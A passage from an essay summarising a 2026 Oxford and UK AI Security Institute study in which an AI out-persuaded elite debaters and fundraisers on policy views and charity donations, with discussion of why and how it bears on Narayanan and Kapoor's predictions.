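The largest test of persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a study led by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

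The human persuaders had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000 for every group except the random members of the public. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The fundraisers had already held a median of roughly 10,000 conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

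| Persuaders | Number | Change in rating (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes only from the coaching experiment, so it is not quite comparable with the others. In that experiment, debaters had eight hours with a tool that showed how the AI would have replied at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual persuader's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average effect. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

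The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come from the quantity of text it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message, produced almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

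Some of the lead may come from the experiment's design. To keep out text written by AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker could prepare paragraphs in advance. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and human persuaders may do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

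### Donations and self-interest

In the fourth experiment, eighteen fundraisers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to donate real money. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers increased it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more certain.

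The effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

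None of this refutes the prediction about persuasion as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. People lose nothing by changing a survey answer. As for donations, Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an earlier test in which AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily, so such a test does not necessarily show whether AI could persuade them to do something dangerous. A gift of less than £1 is even weaker evidence. The prediction may be hard to test properly, because no ethics committee would let researchers try to talk people into seriously harming themselves.

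Their prediction has held up better than their reason for it. They thought people were essentially at the limit in persuasion, but world-class debaters fell well short of what a machine could do in text conversations. They also wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, yet it seems to account for the whole gap in these conversations. They could reply that slow typing is one of the minor weaknesses they meant to allow for, but it would hardly seem minor to anyone who can send messages to millions of people.

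Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have answered the 2026 results. In a September 2025 companion guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Hackenburg and colleagues mention limits of this kind. A persuasive system still has to reach people through platforms that may block it, and few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.
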